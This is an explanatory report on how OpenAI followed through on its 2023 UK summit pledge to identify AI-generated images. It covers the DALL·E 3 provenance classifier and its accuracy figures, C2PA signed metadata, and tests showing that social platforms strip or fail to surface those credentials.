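# OpenAI's 2023 UK summit pledge to identify AI-generated content, and what followed

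## What OpenAI promised in October 2023

In late October 2023, a few days before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT and the DALL·E image generators, published an account of its safety policies. A short section headed "Identifiers of AI-generated material" covered provenance, meaning where content came from and how someone made or edited it. OpenAI promised to develop a technical way to identify images, audio and video from its own models. It also reported early work on software to recognise pictures from DALL·E 3, then its newest image model. OpenAI had not committed to any particular technique in October 2023, but it now puts both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on the images people make with its products.

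In September, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies, and they published their answers on 27 October, before the summit on 1 and 2 November, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The request covered nine areas, including identifiers of AI-generated material, the conditions for pausing work on a dangerous model, and the auditing of training data. The UK government's web page *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collects the answers, with links to seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

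Nobody was legally required to respond, or to do what they had written. OpenAI presented its contribution mostly as a status report, and its accompanying announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, includes the phrase "detailed our progress on frontier AI safety". In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI used stronger terms, counting what it had set out at Bletchley among its "voluntary commitments" and saying it remained committed to fulfilling them. So it seems fair to hold OpenAI to the forward-looking parts of the text, of which the identifiers section has only one.

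### The five sentences

The section is five sentences long, a little over a hundred words. In the first sentence, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was developing "a technical approach to provenance" to help identify audiovisual content from its models. The aim is modest, since OpenAI wrote of helping to identify this content, not of guaranteeing that it would be identified.

OpenAI makes the promise in the second sentence, which says that once the approach exists, "we will be deploying it broadly across our new frontier systems". This wording leaves OpenAI a good deal of room. The obligation starts only when the approach is ready, and OpenAI decides when that is. "Broadly" is weaker than "on all", and "new" excludes systems the company had already released, which arguably include DALL·E 3. "Frontier" had no settled meaning. In its announcement, OpenAI used the word for models that "will exceed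 the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", while the UK government used it for highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task. An image generator fits the UK definition badly, but OpenAI must have meant to include image, audio and video generators, because a provenance system for audiovisual content would otherwise have had almost nothing to mark.

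OpenAI said it was assessing a range of techniques, "each with distinct pros and cons", and sorted them into watermarking, classifiers and metadata. It did not say what the pros and cons were or which technique it favoured.

The last two sentences are a progress report. Since July, OpenAI had been researching and testing a "provenance classifier" to "help us identify" whether DALL·E 3 had made an image. It was evaluating the tool internally and had given a public update in *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, the 19 October post announcing the model's release to ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise customers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings DALL-E 3 image generator to ChatGPT for Enterprise, teases classifier* quoted OpenAI's description of the classifier as "a new internal tool" and reported some early accuracy figures. As that wording suggests, the classifier was for OpenAI's own use. Outsiders, such as newspaper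 editors checking a suspicious picture, could not use it, and OpenAI gave no indication in the summit document of whether or when that would change.

OpenAI also gave no date and no measure by which an outsider could tell whether the approach had worked. It did not mention text, although most people used ChatGPT to write text. It did not name the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with an open standard for signed provenance metadata. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* dates the company's involvement with such standards from 2024, so it would be a mistake to read the October text as a pledge to adopt C2PA.

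OpenAI's wording survives in an unofficial copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, but that copy reproduces a later revision of OpenAI's page. On 31 October 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, which quotes OpenAI calling its plan for severe risks a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". In the archived copy the same sentence has "Preparedness Framework", the name OpenAI adopted afterwards. The identifiers section was probably not revised, since it still describes the classifier as under internal evaluation, and anyone updating it would hardly have left out C2PA. But that is an inference, and a word or two may differ from what OpenAI first published.

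### Metadata, watermarks and classifiers

OpenAI named its three techniques without explaining them. Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded railway station with DALL·E 3 and posts it on a social network. A second person takes a screenshot, and a third reposts it as news.

Metadata is information stored in an image file alongside the image. It can name the tool that made the picture and the time it was created. But it can be lost when the image is shared, because a social network may discard it on upload and a screenshot creates a new file without it.

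A watermark is a signal in the content itself. To add an invisible one, software makes small changes to the pixels that people do not notice but a matching detector can pick up. A screenshot copies the pixels, so the signal may reach the third person's post, but OpenAI claims only that its current watermark "may persist through some edits or transformations". The developer also has to insert the signal when the model makes the picture, so it cannot help identify images made before the system existed.

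A classifier is a separate AI model that estimates, from the image alone, how likely it is that a generator made it. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* defines it similarly. Nobody has to add anything to the image, so someone could run a classifier on the reposted screenshot or on a picture that has never carried a mark. Its weakness is that the result is a probability. It can miss a DALL·E 3 image or flag a real photograph of a flood, and the second error may be worse in a news setting.

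### What the UK government had asked for

Alongside the companies' answers, the UK government published its own guidance, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). It called the document a "potential menu" and stressed that it was not mandatory policy. It suggested three practices for identifying AI-generated content.

The first practice was research into techniques for identifying AI-generated content, including text, photos and videos. The government thought text was especially hard to identify. It outlined one method, which was to make the model slightly more likely to choose certain words so that a detector could find the pattern in a long enough passage. But it said a user might defeat this by having another AI model paraphrase the passage. OpenAI's section gave a reasonable answer for images, but reported only an intention for audio and video and nothing for text.

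The second practice was to explore watermarks that survive changes to the content, including deliberate attempts to remove them. The government warned that developers might have to be careful about how much of their methods they disclosed. OpenAI said only that watermarking was among the techniques it was assessing, and did not discuss removal.

The third was to explore databases of what a model has produced, which auditors and regulators could query. To protect privacy, a company could store hashes, short strings computed from each image, instead of the images themselves. OpenAI did not mention databases.

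The government's three practices do not include metadata, and they mention classifiers only in a remark about the risks of open-sourcing them. The only concrete work OpenAI reported was on a technique the government had hardly discussed. This is a weak criticism of OpenAI, because the government wrote that no identifier was "impossible to circumvent" and hoped that using several together would add friction and cost for people who wanted to deceive.

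The government gave tougher advice in the guidance's section on research into risks. It advised companies to make defensive tools available "at or before the time of system release", and said that it might be important to delay a release until they were ready. One of its examples of such work was helping social media companies to identify AI-generated content. OpenAI, by contrast, had already released DALL·E 3 to paying customers while the classifier was still in internal testing.

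Microsoft and Google DeepMind gave more concrete answers to the same request. Microsoft (2023) named C2PA, which it had co-founded in 2021, and explained how software can bind a sealed record of an image's origin to the image file. Google DeepMind (2023) described SynthID, an invisible watermark it had launched as a test version in August for Google Cloud customers using its Imagen image model. It also listed metadata and a method similar to the government's database idea, logging hashes when content is generated. Both companies were open about the field's limits, especially Google DeepMind.

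The comparison with Microsoft is awkward for OpenAI because Microsoft was offering OpenAI's own model. Microsoft said in *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free* that every image from Bing Image Creator carries Content Credentials, the public name for metadata that follows the C2PA standard. (Microsoft called this an "invisible digital watermark", which confuses metadata with watermarking.) In October 2023, DALL·E 3 images therefore came with a record of their origin if they were made in Bing but not yet if they were made in ChatGPT, so the image model was not what held OpenAI back on metadata.

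### The White House commitment of July 2023

In the October section, "our voluntary commitments" refers to a list that OpenAI and other AI companies had agreed with the White House three months earlier. The fifth item on that list, which OpenAI reproduced on its website, is more specific than anything in the October text. The companies agreed to develop "robust mechanisms, including provenance and/or watermarking systems" for audio and visual content. They also agreed to build "tools or APIs" (an API lets other people's software use a service) to determine whether their own system made a particular piece of content. The watermark or provenance data should identify the service or model, but need not identify the user. The companies also agreed to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a common technical framework.

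OpenAI repeated hardly any of this detail in October. Its stated purpose had also narrowed. The July commitment was to "enable users to understand" whether content is AI-generated, but in October OpenAI was testing a tool to help itself rather than users.

However, any commitment in the July text that refers to specific models covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The companies' examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and, for image generation, DALL-E 2. DALL·E 3 seems to qualify, and OpenAI treated it as covered, describing its red-teaming of the model (testing by people who try to make it misbehave) as "within the scope of our voluntary commitments".

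The provenance item also covers only in-scope systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". DALL·E 3 came out before OpenAI had such a system, so on a strict reading the company had no duty to mark the model's images, then or later. The words "once" and "new" in the October promise leave the same gap. Only the sentence about detection tools has no such condition, so the classifier is the part of OpenAI's progress report most clearly linked to what it had signed in July, even though nobody outside the company could use it yet. The commitment also excluded the default voices of AI assistants and content that people can readily distinguish from reality.

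### Two outside assessments

The quickest systematic check on the companies' policies came from 15 researchers and regulation experts writing for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues counted 42 practices in the government's guidance and scored each company on every one: 2 points if its policy met the practice, 1 for "maybe" and 0 if it failed. At least two people checked each score. OpenAI got 74% of the 84 available points, behind Anthropic (82%), Google DeepMind (75%) and Microsoft (75%), and ahead of Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%).

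The 74% is OpenAI's overall score and doesn't show how it did on identifiers. If the government's three identifier practices are three of the 42, they were worth six points at most, and OpenAI could have earned all six or none of them and still reached its total. In explaining where OpenAI lost points, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues pointed mainly to its unpublished policy on scaling up dangerous capabilities and, to a lesser degree, to its security controls, and did not mention identifiers. They were also scoring what companies had written, not what the companies' products did.

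MIRI's response discusses identifiers as part of the government's request, not as part of OpenAI's answer. Its main author, Nate Soares, called them "good infrastructure to build out", especially if that meant "building the capacity to track down violations". He wanted governments to be able to find out who is building AI and whether they are taking basic precautions, and he saw identifiers as a possible step towards that. He was not really concerned with fake pictures. He said he would give every company an F for its policies as a whole, and he ranked OpenAI's second best.

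His colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the documents more closely, ranked OpenAI equal with Anthropic. But he wrote that unless a company rejects the question or gives a plainly bad answer, "there isn't actually much to evaluate", and that a meaningful judgement would have to draw on the companies' track records.

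## The DALL·E 3 image classifier and its testers

### Why OpenAI built a classifier first

In a March 2024 case study for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups, OpenAI explained why it had started with a classifier. It wrote that it had begun discussing image provenance seriously in early 2023 and had compared metadata, watermarks and classifiers. Metadata was easy to add and, in principle, anyone who came across an image could read it, but it was also easy to remove, and few browsers and platforms supported it. OpenAI thought determined people could evade watermarks fairly easily too. It expected a classifier to work better on screenshots and cropped images.

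OpenAI had wanted to reduce the harm its images might do, give the public more context about them, and at least match what other companies were promising. It decided that no existing technique could do all of this, and put accuracy and durability first. It accepted that a classifier "does not inherently provide consumer or public visibility into image provenance". Someone looking at a picture sees no label, and OpenAI decides who may use the classifier to check it. OpenAI expected mostly internal benefits. It would learn how people spread and misused its images, and could then improve its safeguards. The case study's title, *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image*, fits the signed metadata that OpenAI had begun adding by then better than it fits the classifier, which builds nothing into an image.

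OpenAI also had in mind the recent failure of its free tool for spotting AI-written text, which it had released on 31 January 2023, partly because teachers were asking what such tools could do. In OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool caught 26% of the AI-written texts in an English "challenge set" (its detection rate) and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones (its false positive rate). At those rates, if a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays, the tool would catch about five of them and wrongly accuse about seven students who had done their own work.

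OpenAI warned users not to treat the tool's results as their main evidence. On 20 July it withdrew the tool, citing its "low rate of accuracy". Academics had been warning that students accused based on AI detectors would have little means of defending themselves, according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. In the case study, OpenAI said it also withdrew the tool because it was concerned that people would base consequential decisions on it despite the warnings. It concluded that users may overlook a detector's limits even when its developer states them clearly. This experience probably explains much of OpenAI's caution about letting others use the image classifier.

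### The internal results

OpenAI published results for the image classifier in October 2023 and May 2024, and the two sets measure slightly different things. In October, OpenAI reported that the classifier was over 99% accurate at identifying whether an unmodified image came from DALL·E. Accuracy stayed above 95% after common edits, such as cropping, resizing and JPEG compression, or when text or pieces of real photographs were pasted over small parts of the image.

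Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right. It combines two different errors, missing DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagging others, and it depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose half of the test images come from DALL·E 3 and half are real photographs. A score of 95% could mean that the classifier misses a tenth of the DALL·E 3 images and flags no photographs, or that it finds every DALL·E 3 image and wrongly flags a tenth of the photographs. A newspaper could use the first classifier, but the second would be dangerous. OpenAI did not say how the errors divided between the two kinds, how many images it tested or where the non-DALL·E images came from.

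OpenAI wrote that the classifier could only indicate that an image was likely to be from DALL·E, and did not yet allow "definitive conclusions". In *OpenAI hesitates on releasing its AI image detector*, Browning (2023) reported that the company had discussed at length whether to release the tool but had not decided, because it did not yet meet the company's quality standards.

The May 2024 results are more useful because they separate the types of error. OpenAI said that an early version of the classifier correctly identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly attributed fewer than about 0.5% of non-AI images to DALL·E 3. It also flagged about 5–10% of images from other AI models. (Several news reports gave the first figure as 98.8%, among them The Star's *OpenAI releases ‘deepfake’ detector to disinformation researchers* (2024), a reprinted New York Times story.) Compression, cropping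 and changes in colour saturation had little effect, but other edits made the classifier less accurate. OpenAI didn't quantify the effect of edits this time, so readers can't tell from the two announcements whether the classifier had improved over the winter.

### What the 5–10% figure means

The classifier is meant to detect whether DALL·E 3 made an image, so it is wrong if it flags a picture from Midjourney, a rival image generator. The 5–10% figure is therefore a rate of false attribution, and a lower number would be better.

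Several reports mistook the figure for other models' images for a detection rate. The Decoder wrote that the classifier had identified "only" 5 to 10 percent of these images as AI-generated. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Deepfake Detector Can Spot Images Generated by DALL-E* (2024) made the same mistake and added "for now", which suggests that OpenAI would try to raise the number. The Star, by contrast, explained that the tool was not designed to detect images from other generators. OpenAI's wording contributed to the confusion, since it used "incorrectly tagged" for non-AI images but the neutral word "flags" for other models' images. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, was clearer in a letter to the US senator Mark Warner later that month, which said that the classifier was "less reliable in distinguishing" DALL·E 3 images from those of other AI models (Makanju, 2024).

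PetaPixel also credited the classifier's accuracy to the metadata in DALL·E 3 images, and Videomaker's *OpenAI trials deepfake detector for DALL-E* said the classifier worked by reading that metadata. This is wrong, but the confusion is understandable because OpenAI announced the classifier and its work on metadata in the same post. A classifier that depended on metadata would fail on any screenshot, and OpenAI built this one largely to avoid that problem.

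### How often a flag would be right

The share of flagged images that come from DALL·E 3 depends on how common DALL·E 3 images are among the pictures someone checks, so it can differ from the 98% detection rate. The table applies OpenAI's May 2024 rates to a hypothetical set of 10,000 images, 100 of them from DALL·E 3. In the middle column, none of the other 9,900 images were made by AI. In the right-hand column, other AI models made 1,000 of them.

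| | No other AI images | 1,000 images from other AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags on DALL·E 3 images | 98 | 98 |
| False flags on non-AI images | up to about 50 | up to about 45 |
| False flags on other models' images | 0 | 50 to 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 66% | about 40% to 51% |

So even in the easier case, about one flag in three could be wrong. If other AI images are in circulation, as they were in 2024, a flag is about as likely to be wrong as right.

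These numbers depend heavily on the false positive rate, for which OpenAI gave only an upper limit. If the true rate were 0.1%, about 91% of the flags in the easier case would be correct. If DALL·E 3 had made half of the 10,000 images, nearly all of the flags would be correct even at a rate of 0.5%. The classifier's flags would therefore be much more reliable for pictures that someone already had reason to suspect than for every picture uploaded to a website.

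The classifier's accuracy also depends on what the person checking wants to know. If they only want to know whether a picture is AI-made, it doesn't matter that the classifier mistook Midjourney images for DALL·E 3 ones, and about 77% to 82% of the flags in the right-hand column would be correct. But the classifier would have flagged fewer than one in five of the 1,100 AI images, so the person checking could conclude very little from the absence of a flag. OpenAI wanted to trace misuse of its own product, so for its purposes every rival's image flagged as DALL·E 3 was an error.

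The rates came from OpenAI's own test images and might not hold for other images. Sandhini Agarwal, who led trustworthy AI work at OpenAI, discussed the problem with the technology newsletter Platformer. *Inside OpenAI’s new plan for fighting deepfakes* reported a concern that the classifier might wrongly flag pictures from non-Western countries, because its underlying data might contain too few of them. OpenAI had given a similar warning about its text classifier, noting that such systems can be extremely confident and wrong on material unlike their training data. If the false positive rate for photographs from one country were 2% instead of 0.5%, about two flags in three would be false in the easier case.

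According to OpenAI's *DALL·E Detection Classifier Access Program* (2024), the tool returned a numerical score as well as a true or false answer. A user such as a newsroom could therefore reduce false flags by acting only on very high scores, but it would then miss more DALL·E 3 images. Outsiders could not work out how many more, because OpenAI published only one pair of rates in May, at a single setting.

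### Who could use it

At first OpenAI planned to include a fairly broad range of outside testers. In a January 2024 post about that year's elections, OpenAI (2024) said it would soon give access to a first group that included journalists, platforms and researchers. It repeated that list in the March case study and aimed to give them access in the first half of the year.

OpenAI met the target, but for a narrower group. On 7 May it opened applications to a first group of testers that included research labs and "research-oriented journalism nonprofits", but did not clearly include ordinary newspapers. Platformer reported that OpenAI was not yet sharing the tool with platforms such as Facebook or Instagram, although it hoped the classifier would eventually help check uploads that had no metadata. Agarwal said OpenAI needed to understand the tool "much more before it's let loose in the wild".

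There is a decent case for making the platforms wait for access. A social network that ran the classifier on a million ordinary photographs could wrongly flag up to 5,000 of them, and it might label or hide them without anyone checking. But deceptive pictures would do their damage on the platforms, and OpenAI had written in the case study that giving social media companies access might be appropriate if the classifier was to reduce harm.

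OpenAI's general reasons for limiting access were that the tool was new and that it did not want to promise too much. It worried about giving politicians, the media and the public false confidence. It also acknowledged that making a tool hold up against people trying to beat it "trades off against openness and accessibility". It did not explain why, but presumably anyone with unlimited access could keep editing an image until the classifier no longer flagged it.

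OpenAI invited applicants to test the classifier on medical images and photorealistic simulations, look for biases, attack it with manipulated pictures and compare it with human judges. It also wanted studies of how common AI images were online, and guidelines to help fact-checkers interpret the classifier's results. Successful applicants would get credits to cover the cost of using the tool. Applications were due by 31 July and applicants would hear by 31 August, so a team accepted on that last day would have had about two months before the US election on 5 November.

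Research labs and nonprofits also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI called the agreement "essential for a controlled review of intended publications" and said it would protect preliminary findings. It is unclear from the programme's public description whether OpenAI could block a paper or only comment on it before publication.

The tool was closed to the public, so an editor with a suspicious picture of a flooded station was no better off in May 2024 than in October 2023. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst whom TechTarget quoted at the time, called the release "belated but welcome" and said that no company could solve the problem alone.

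The public could not test the DALL·E 3 classifier either, because it was closed, and had only OpenAI's word for how well it worked. Anyone could use the old text classifier, so outsiders could measure its accuracy. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) tested it on human and machine-written academic text, counted every "unclear" verdict as an error, and found that the results were very sensitive to the length of the passage. Outsiders also tested the public check for OpenAI's watermark after it opened in 2026. Within about two months, *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) had reported results for that check on images from the social network X, including no false flags on the non-AI ones.

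I think OpenAI's worry about misuse was reasonable, given what had happened with the text classifier. But it justifies restricting who can run the tool, not withholding the size and make-up of the test set, which OpenAI could have published without giving anyone access. OpenAI didn't publish them, so independent evidence about the classifier depended on the testers publishing their findings.

### What came of the programme

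In an update on 14 May 2024, OpenAI said it had recently begun giving researchers early access to the classifier. That September, it said it was sharing the classifier with research labs and journalism nonprofits, in a statement for the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, where companies reported on their pledge to counter deceptive AI in elections. It did not name the participants or say how many there were.

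A limited search in late 2026 found no published study by any of the outside testers, no figure for how many OpenAI had admitted, and no announcement that the programme had ended. The search may have missed a study. It is also possible that OpenAI admitted few teams, that the results stayed private under the non-disclosure agreement, or that newer image models overtook the work before anyone finished it. The 98% and 0.5% figures still have no known outside confirmation, more than two years after OpenAI said it wanted "to enable independent research" on the classifier.

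OpenAI seems to have moved on from the classifier quite quickly. In April 2025 it answered a questionnaire on AI safety practices for the G7 group of large economies. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers signed metadata, watermarks for audio and video, an education fund and a US government task force under the heading of provenance, but not the classifier. OpenAI gave this list in answer to two questions. One was about tools that let users identify AI content, which the classifier never did, but the other was about OpenAI's research on provenance, where the classifier clearly belonged.

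By then OpenAI had a newer image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. The access programme covered only DALL·E 3, and there is no sign that OpenAI extended the classifier to later models. A classifier trained to recognise one model's pictures may not recognise those made by a later model, so the developer has to keep testing and retraining it.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the classifier as an "initial research preview" from 2024. OpenAI said that it had used what it learned from the preview in its public checking tool, but did not explain what it had learned. Unlike the classifier, the new tool looks for signed metadata and a watermark. Some groups that had little or no access to the classifier are now better served, because OpenAI's *Content Provenance API* invites newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators to apply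 for permission to check images in larger numbers.

The current checks can miss images from older models or from before OpenAI added any signals, according to their documentation, OpenAI's *Content provenance*. For example, a picture made with DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT in October 2023 has neither the metadata nor the watermark. The classifier was OpenAI's only tool that could have identified such a picture, and the public never got to use it.

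## Signed metadata on OpenAI's images from February 2024

In February 2024, OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, to its images. Anyone can read this metadata, whereas only OpenAI and the testers it approved could run the classifier. OpenAI had first preferred a classifier, partly because metadata is easy to remove. Tests on social media in 2025 and 2026 showed that removal was a problem, though not the only one.

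### How a C2PA manifest works

C2PA calls the signed record in a file a manifest. Its *Content Credentials* (2026), the January 2026 version of the specification, describes how software makes and checks one. In the earlier example of the flooded railway station, someone could instead make the picture in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's software first writes statements about the image, which C2PA calls assertions. Most are optional, but every manifest needs two (C2PA, 2025). One lists the actions that the signer says took place, such as "created" or "edited". The other contains a hash, which is a short string computed from the file without its manifest. The hash would be different if anyone changed even one pixel.

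Next, the software lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with OpenAI's secret key. A certificate links OpenAI's name to the matching public key, much as a certificate lets a web browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. The assertions, the claim and the signature make up the manifest, which the software embeds in the image file.

Anyone can then upload the image to a checking site such as Content Credentials Verify. The site checks the signature with the public key, and this check fails if someone has changed the claim. The site also recomputes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

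A correct signature doesn't prove that a manifest came from OpenAI, because a forger could write one with OpenAI's name in it and sign it with a home-made certificate. C2PA therefore distinguishes "valid" manifests from "trusted" ones. A manifest is valid if it has the right format, the signature matches and the certificate was in force at the time. It is trusted only if the certificate also comes from an authority that the checking software accepts, and C2PA publishes a list of such authorities. The forger's manifest might be valid but not trusted, so someone who only looked for OpenAI's name could still mistake it for a real one.

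### One image, four outcomes

If nobody has changed the file since ChatGPT made it, the signature and the hash both match. The checker then shows that OpenAI signed this exact file and which tool made it. C2PA states explicitly that credentials do not establish whether a picture is true. OpenAI also warns on its help page that a signal alone doesn't show how much of the content its tools generated. Someone who uploads a real photograph of the station and asks ChatGPT to brighten it may also get a file with OpenAI's credentials.

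If someone paints out the station's name in a program that ignores C2PA, the program may drop the manifest when it saves the file. If it keeps the manifest, the hash no longer matches and the checker reports the manifest as invalid. This shows that something has changed, but not what. OpenAI tells developers not to treat an invalid manifest as reliable evidence of where an image came from.

If the person paints out the name in an editor that supports C2PA, the editor keeps the old manifest and adds a new one, as C2PA recommends in its guidance for developers. The new manifest has its own hash and signature, lists the original picture as an "ingredient", and records whether the original's manifest passed the checks. A checker can then show that OpenAI's tool made the picture and that another program edited it. The editor may delete some older assertions, for example to protect someone's privacy,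 but it must record the deletion. The specification does not let it delete the list of actions or the hash.

A screenshot copies none of this, so the checker finds nothing.

A trusted manifest from OpenAI is therefore strong evidence that a picture passed through OpenAI's tools, but a missing manifest is very weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose 95 of every 100 ChatGPT images lose their manifests before reaching a newspaper editor. An editor who started with even odds that ChatGPT had made the station picture should lower that estimate only to about 49% after finding no manifest. If every ChatGPT image kept its manifest, a missing one would rule ChatGPT out. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* compares a picture without credentials to a cereal box without a nutrition label, whose buyer doesn't know what is inside but has no particular reason to think it is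 bad.

### From the elections post to later models

On 15 January 2024, in a post about that year's elections, OpenAI announced that it would implement C2PA's credentials for DALL·E 3 images. The Mail & Guardian's *OpenAI to launch anti-disinformation tools for 2024 elections* (2024), an AFP story from the following day, quotes the post as "Early this year, we will implement". The post now reads "We implemented" but still carries the January date, so OpenAI evidently changed the tense later.

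OpenAI introduced the credentials on 6 February, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Announces Watermark For Authenticating DALL-E 3 Images* (the headline wrongly calls the metadata a watermark). OpenAI's help page from the time survives in a forum post, *OpenAI adds C2PA metadata and signature to DALL-E 3 AI-generated images*. OpenAI wrote there that images from ChatGPT on the web and from its API for DALL·E 3 now carried the metadata, and that all mobile users would have it by 12 February. Text and voice did not carry it, and VentureBeat pointed out that older images didn't either.

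OpenAI gave three examples of what the metadata did to file sizes:

| Image | Without metadata | With metadata | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG from the API | 3.1 MB | 3.2 MB | 3% |
| WebP from the API | 287 KB | 302 KB | 5% |
| WebP from ChatGPT | 287 KB | 381 KB | 32% |

The ChatGPT file probably grew more because it carried two manifests, one recording the image's creation with DALL·E 3 and another recording its appearance in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI equips DALL-E 3 with C2PA metadata* notes that a checker can use the extra manifest to tell ChatGPT images from API images. OpenAI expected the metadata to have a negligible effect on speed and none on image quality, so neither looks like a serious obstacle to adding it.

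On 7 May OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee, whose members included Adobe, the BBC, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Sony (C2PA, 2024). OpenAI promised to add the metadata to videos from its Sora model once it launched the model broadly. It also joined Microsoft in a $2 million fund for AI education, which it hoped would help people understand provenance standards.

That August, OpenAI described how it had extended the credentials to cover edits, since users could now change DALL·E 3 images inside ChatGPT. In its example, someone had added a Santa hat to a picture of a caterpillar. The updated credentials recorded the tool, the edit and the conversion to another file format.

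When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in autumn 2025, it said that all Sora videos embedded C2PA metadata, but outside checks found some videos without it. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, a user reported finding no metadata in downloads with Sora's visible watermark, only in the unmarked downloads available to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan. The Washington Post did find the metadata in its own Sora video that October, but reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither metadata nor a visible watermark. In early 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that Sora's download button preserved the metadata, while right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it.

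The tests were small, and OpenAI may have changed its software between them, which could explain why their results for ordinary downloads differ. But the word "all" was wrong for at least the developer version. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora.

Coverage of images has since improved. By June 2026 OpenAI was putting the metadata, along with the SynthID watermark, on images from ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex. By November it was also adding credentials to PDFs from supported tools. It made an exception for API models it planned to retire soon, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, but didn't say whether their images lacked the metadata, the watermark or both. It said watermark coverage varied for OpenAI models used through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and referred those customers to Microsoft.

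### The criticism that OpenAI made itself

On the day it launched the credentials, OpenAI wrote that metadata was "not a silver bullet", because most social media platforms removed it from uploads and a screenshot could remove it too. VentureBeat added that even when the metadata survived, casual viewers would not see it unless they opened the file's description. Earlier the same day, Meta had previewed a visible label for AI images on its platforms.

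Platforms can strip credentials without intending to hide anything. A social network usually resizes or compresses an upload so that it loads quickly, which changes the file's bytes. Even if the network kept the old manifest, the hash would no longer match. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely remove or corrupt credentials in this way. To keep the credentials working, the network has to act as a C2PA tool itself and sign a new manifest that declares the change.

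C2PA offers a partial remedy called durable Content Credentials. Someone stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository, and software finds it using an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint (a description of the picture that stays roughly the same after resizing). This could also help with screenshots, but only if someone runs the repository and the checking software consults it. Fingerprints can also produce near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person review those results.

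OpenAI answered the objection in May 2024. It accepted that people could remove the metadata or make deceptive content without it, but argued that "they cannot easily fake or alter this information". It also predicted that credentials would become more useful as more companies adopted the standard, and that people would eventually expect them. OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal told Platformer that this was "a collective action problem", with OpenAI only one of many actors.

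The first half of the answer is sound as far as the cryptography goes, because a forger would need either OpenAI's secret key or a reader who didn't check whether the manifest was trusted. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) is more sceptical, and warns that people can remove, forge or degrade provenance signals with fairly simple manipulation. But its warning covers watermarks and other tracing tools together, so it is not direct evidence that anyone can easily forge a C2PA signature.

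The second half depends on what other companies do. Adoption has grown enormously by one measure, C2PA's count of members and affiliates with live uses of Content Credentials, which was more than 6,000 in early 2026. But that count includes camera makers, software companies and many others, and it does not measure how often people on social networks learn that a picture came from AI.

### What happened when people posted AI content

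In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. Its article *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that every platform removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description, where viewers had to click to see it. The notice described the clip as "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

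The test used a single video, so it can't show how often each platform fails. It was also slightly unfair to Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to label AI images but not video. But TikTok and LinkedIn had promised to use Content Credentials to label AI video, and all eight platforms lost the data. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own some of the biggest platforms, sat on C2PA's steering committee. The Post concluded that without the platforms the system was "effectively useless". That is about right for people who see the video in a feed, but it goes a little too far because an editor who obtains the original file can still check it.

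Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published a larger test the same month. Over three weeks, it put up 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool.

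Indicator repeated the exercise the following March, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Results also depended on how the author made the content and which device he used to upload it.

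These percentages combine content from several companies, so they are not success rates for OpenAI's credentials. OpenAI's images seem to have done better than some others. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the press industry body that maintains photo metadata standards, reports that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's, although both companies used the same standard.

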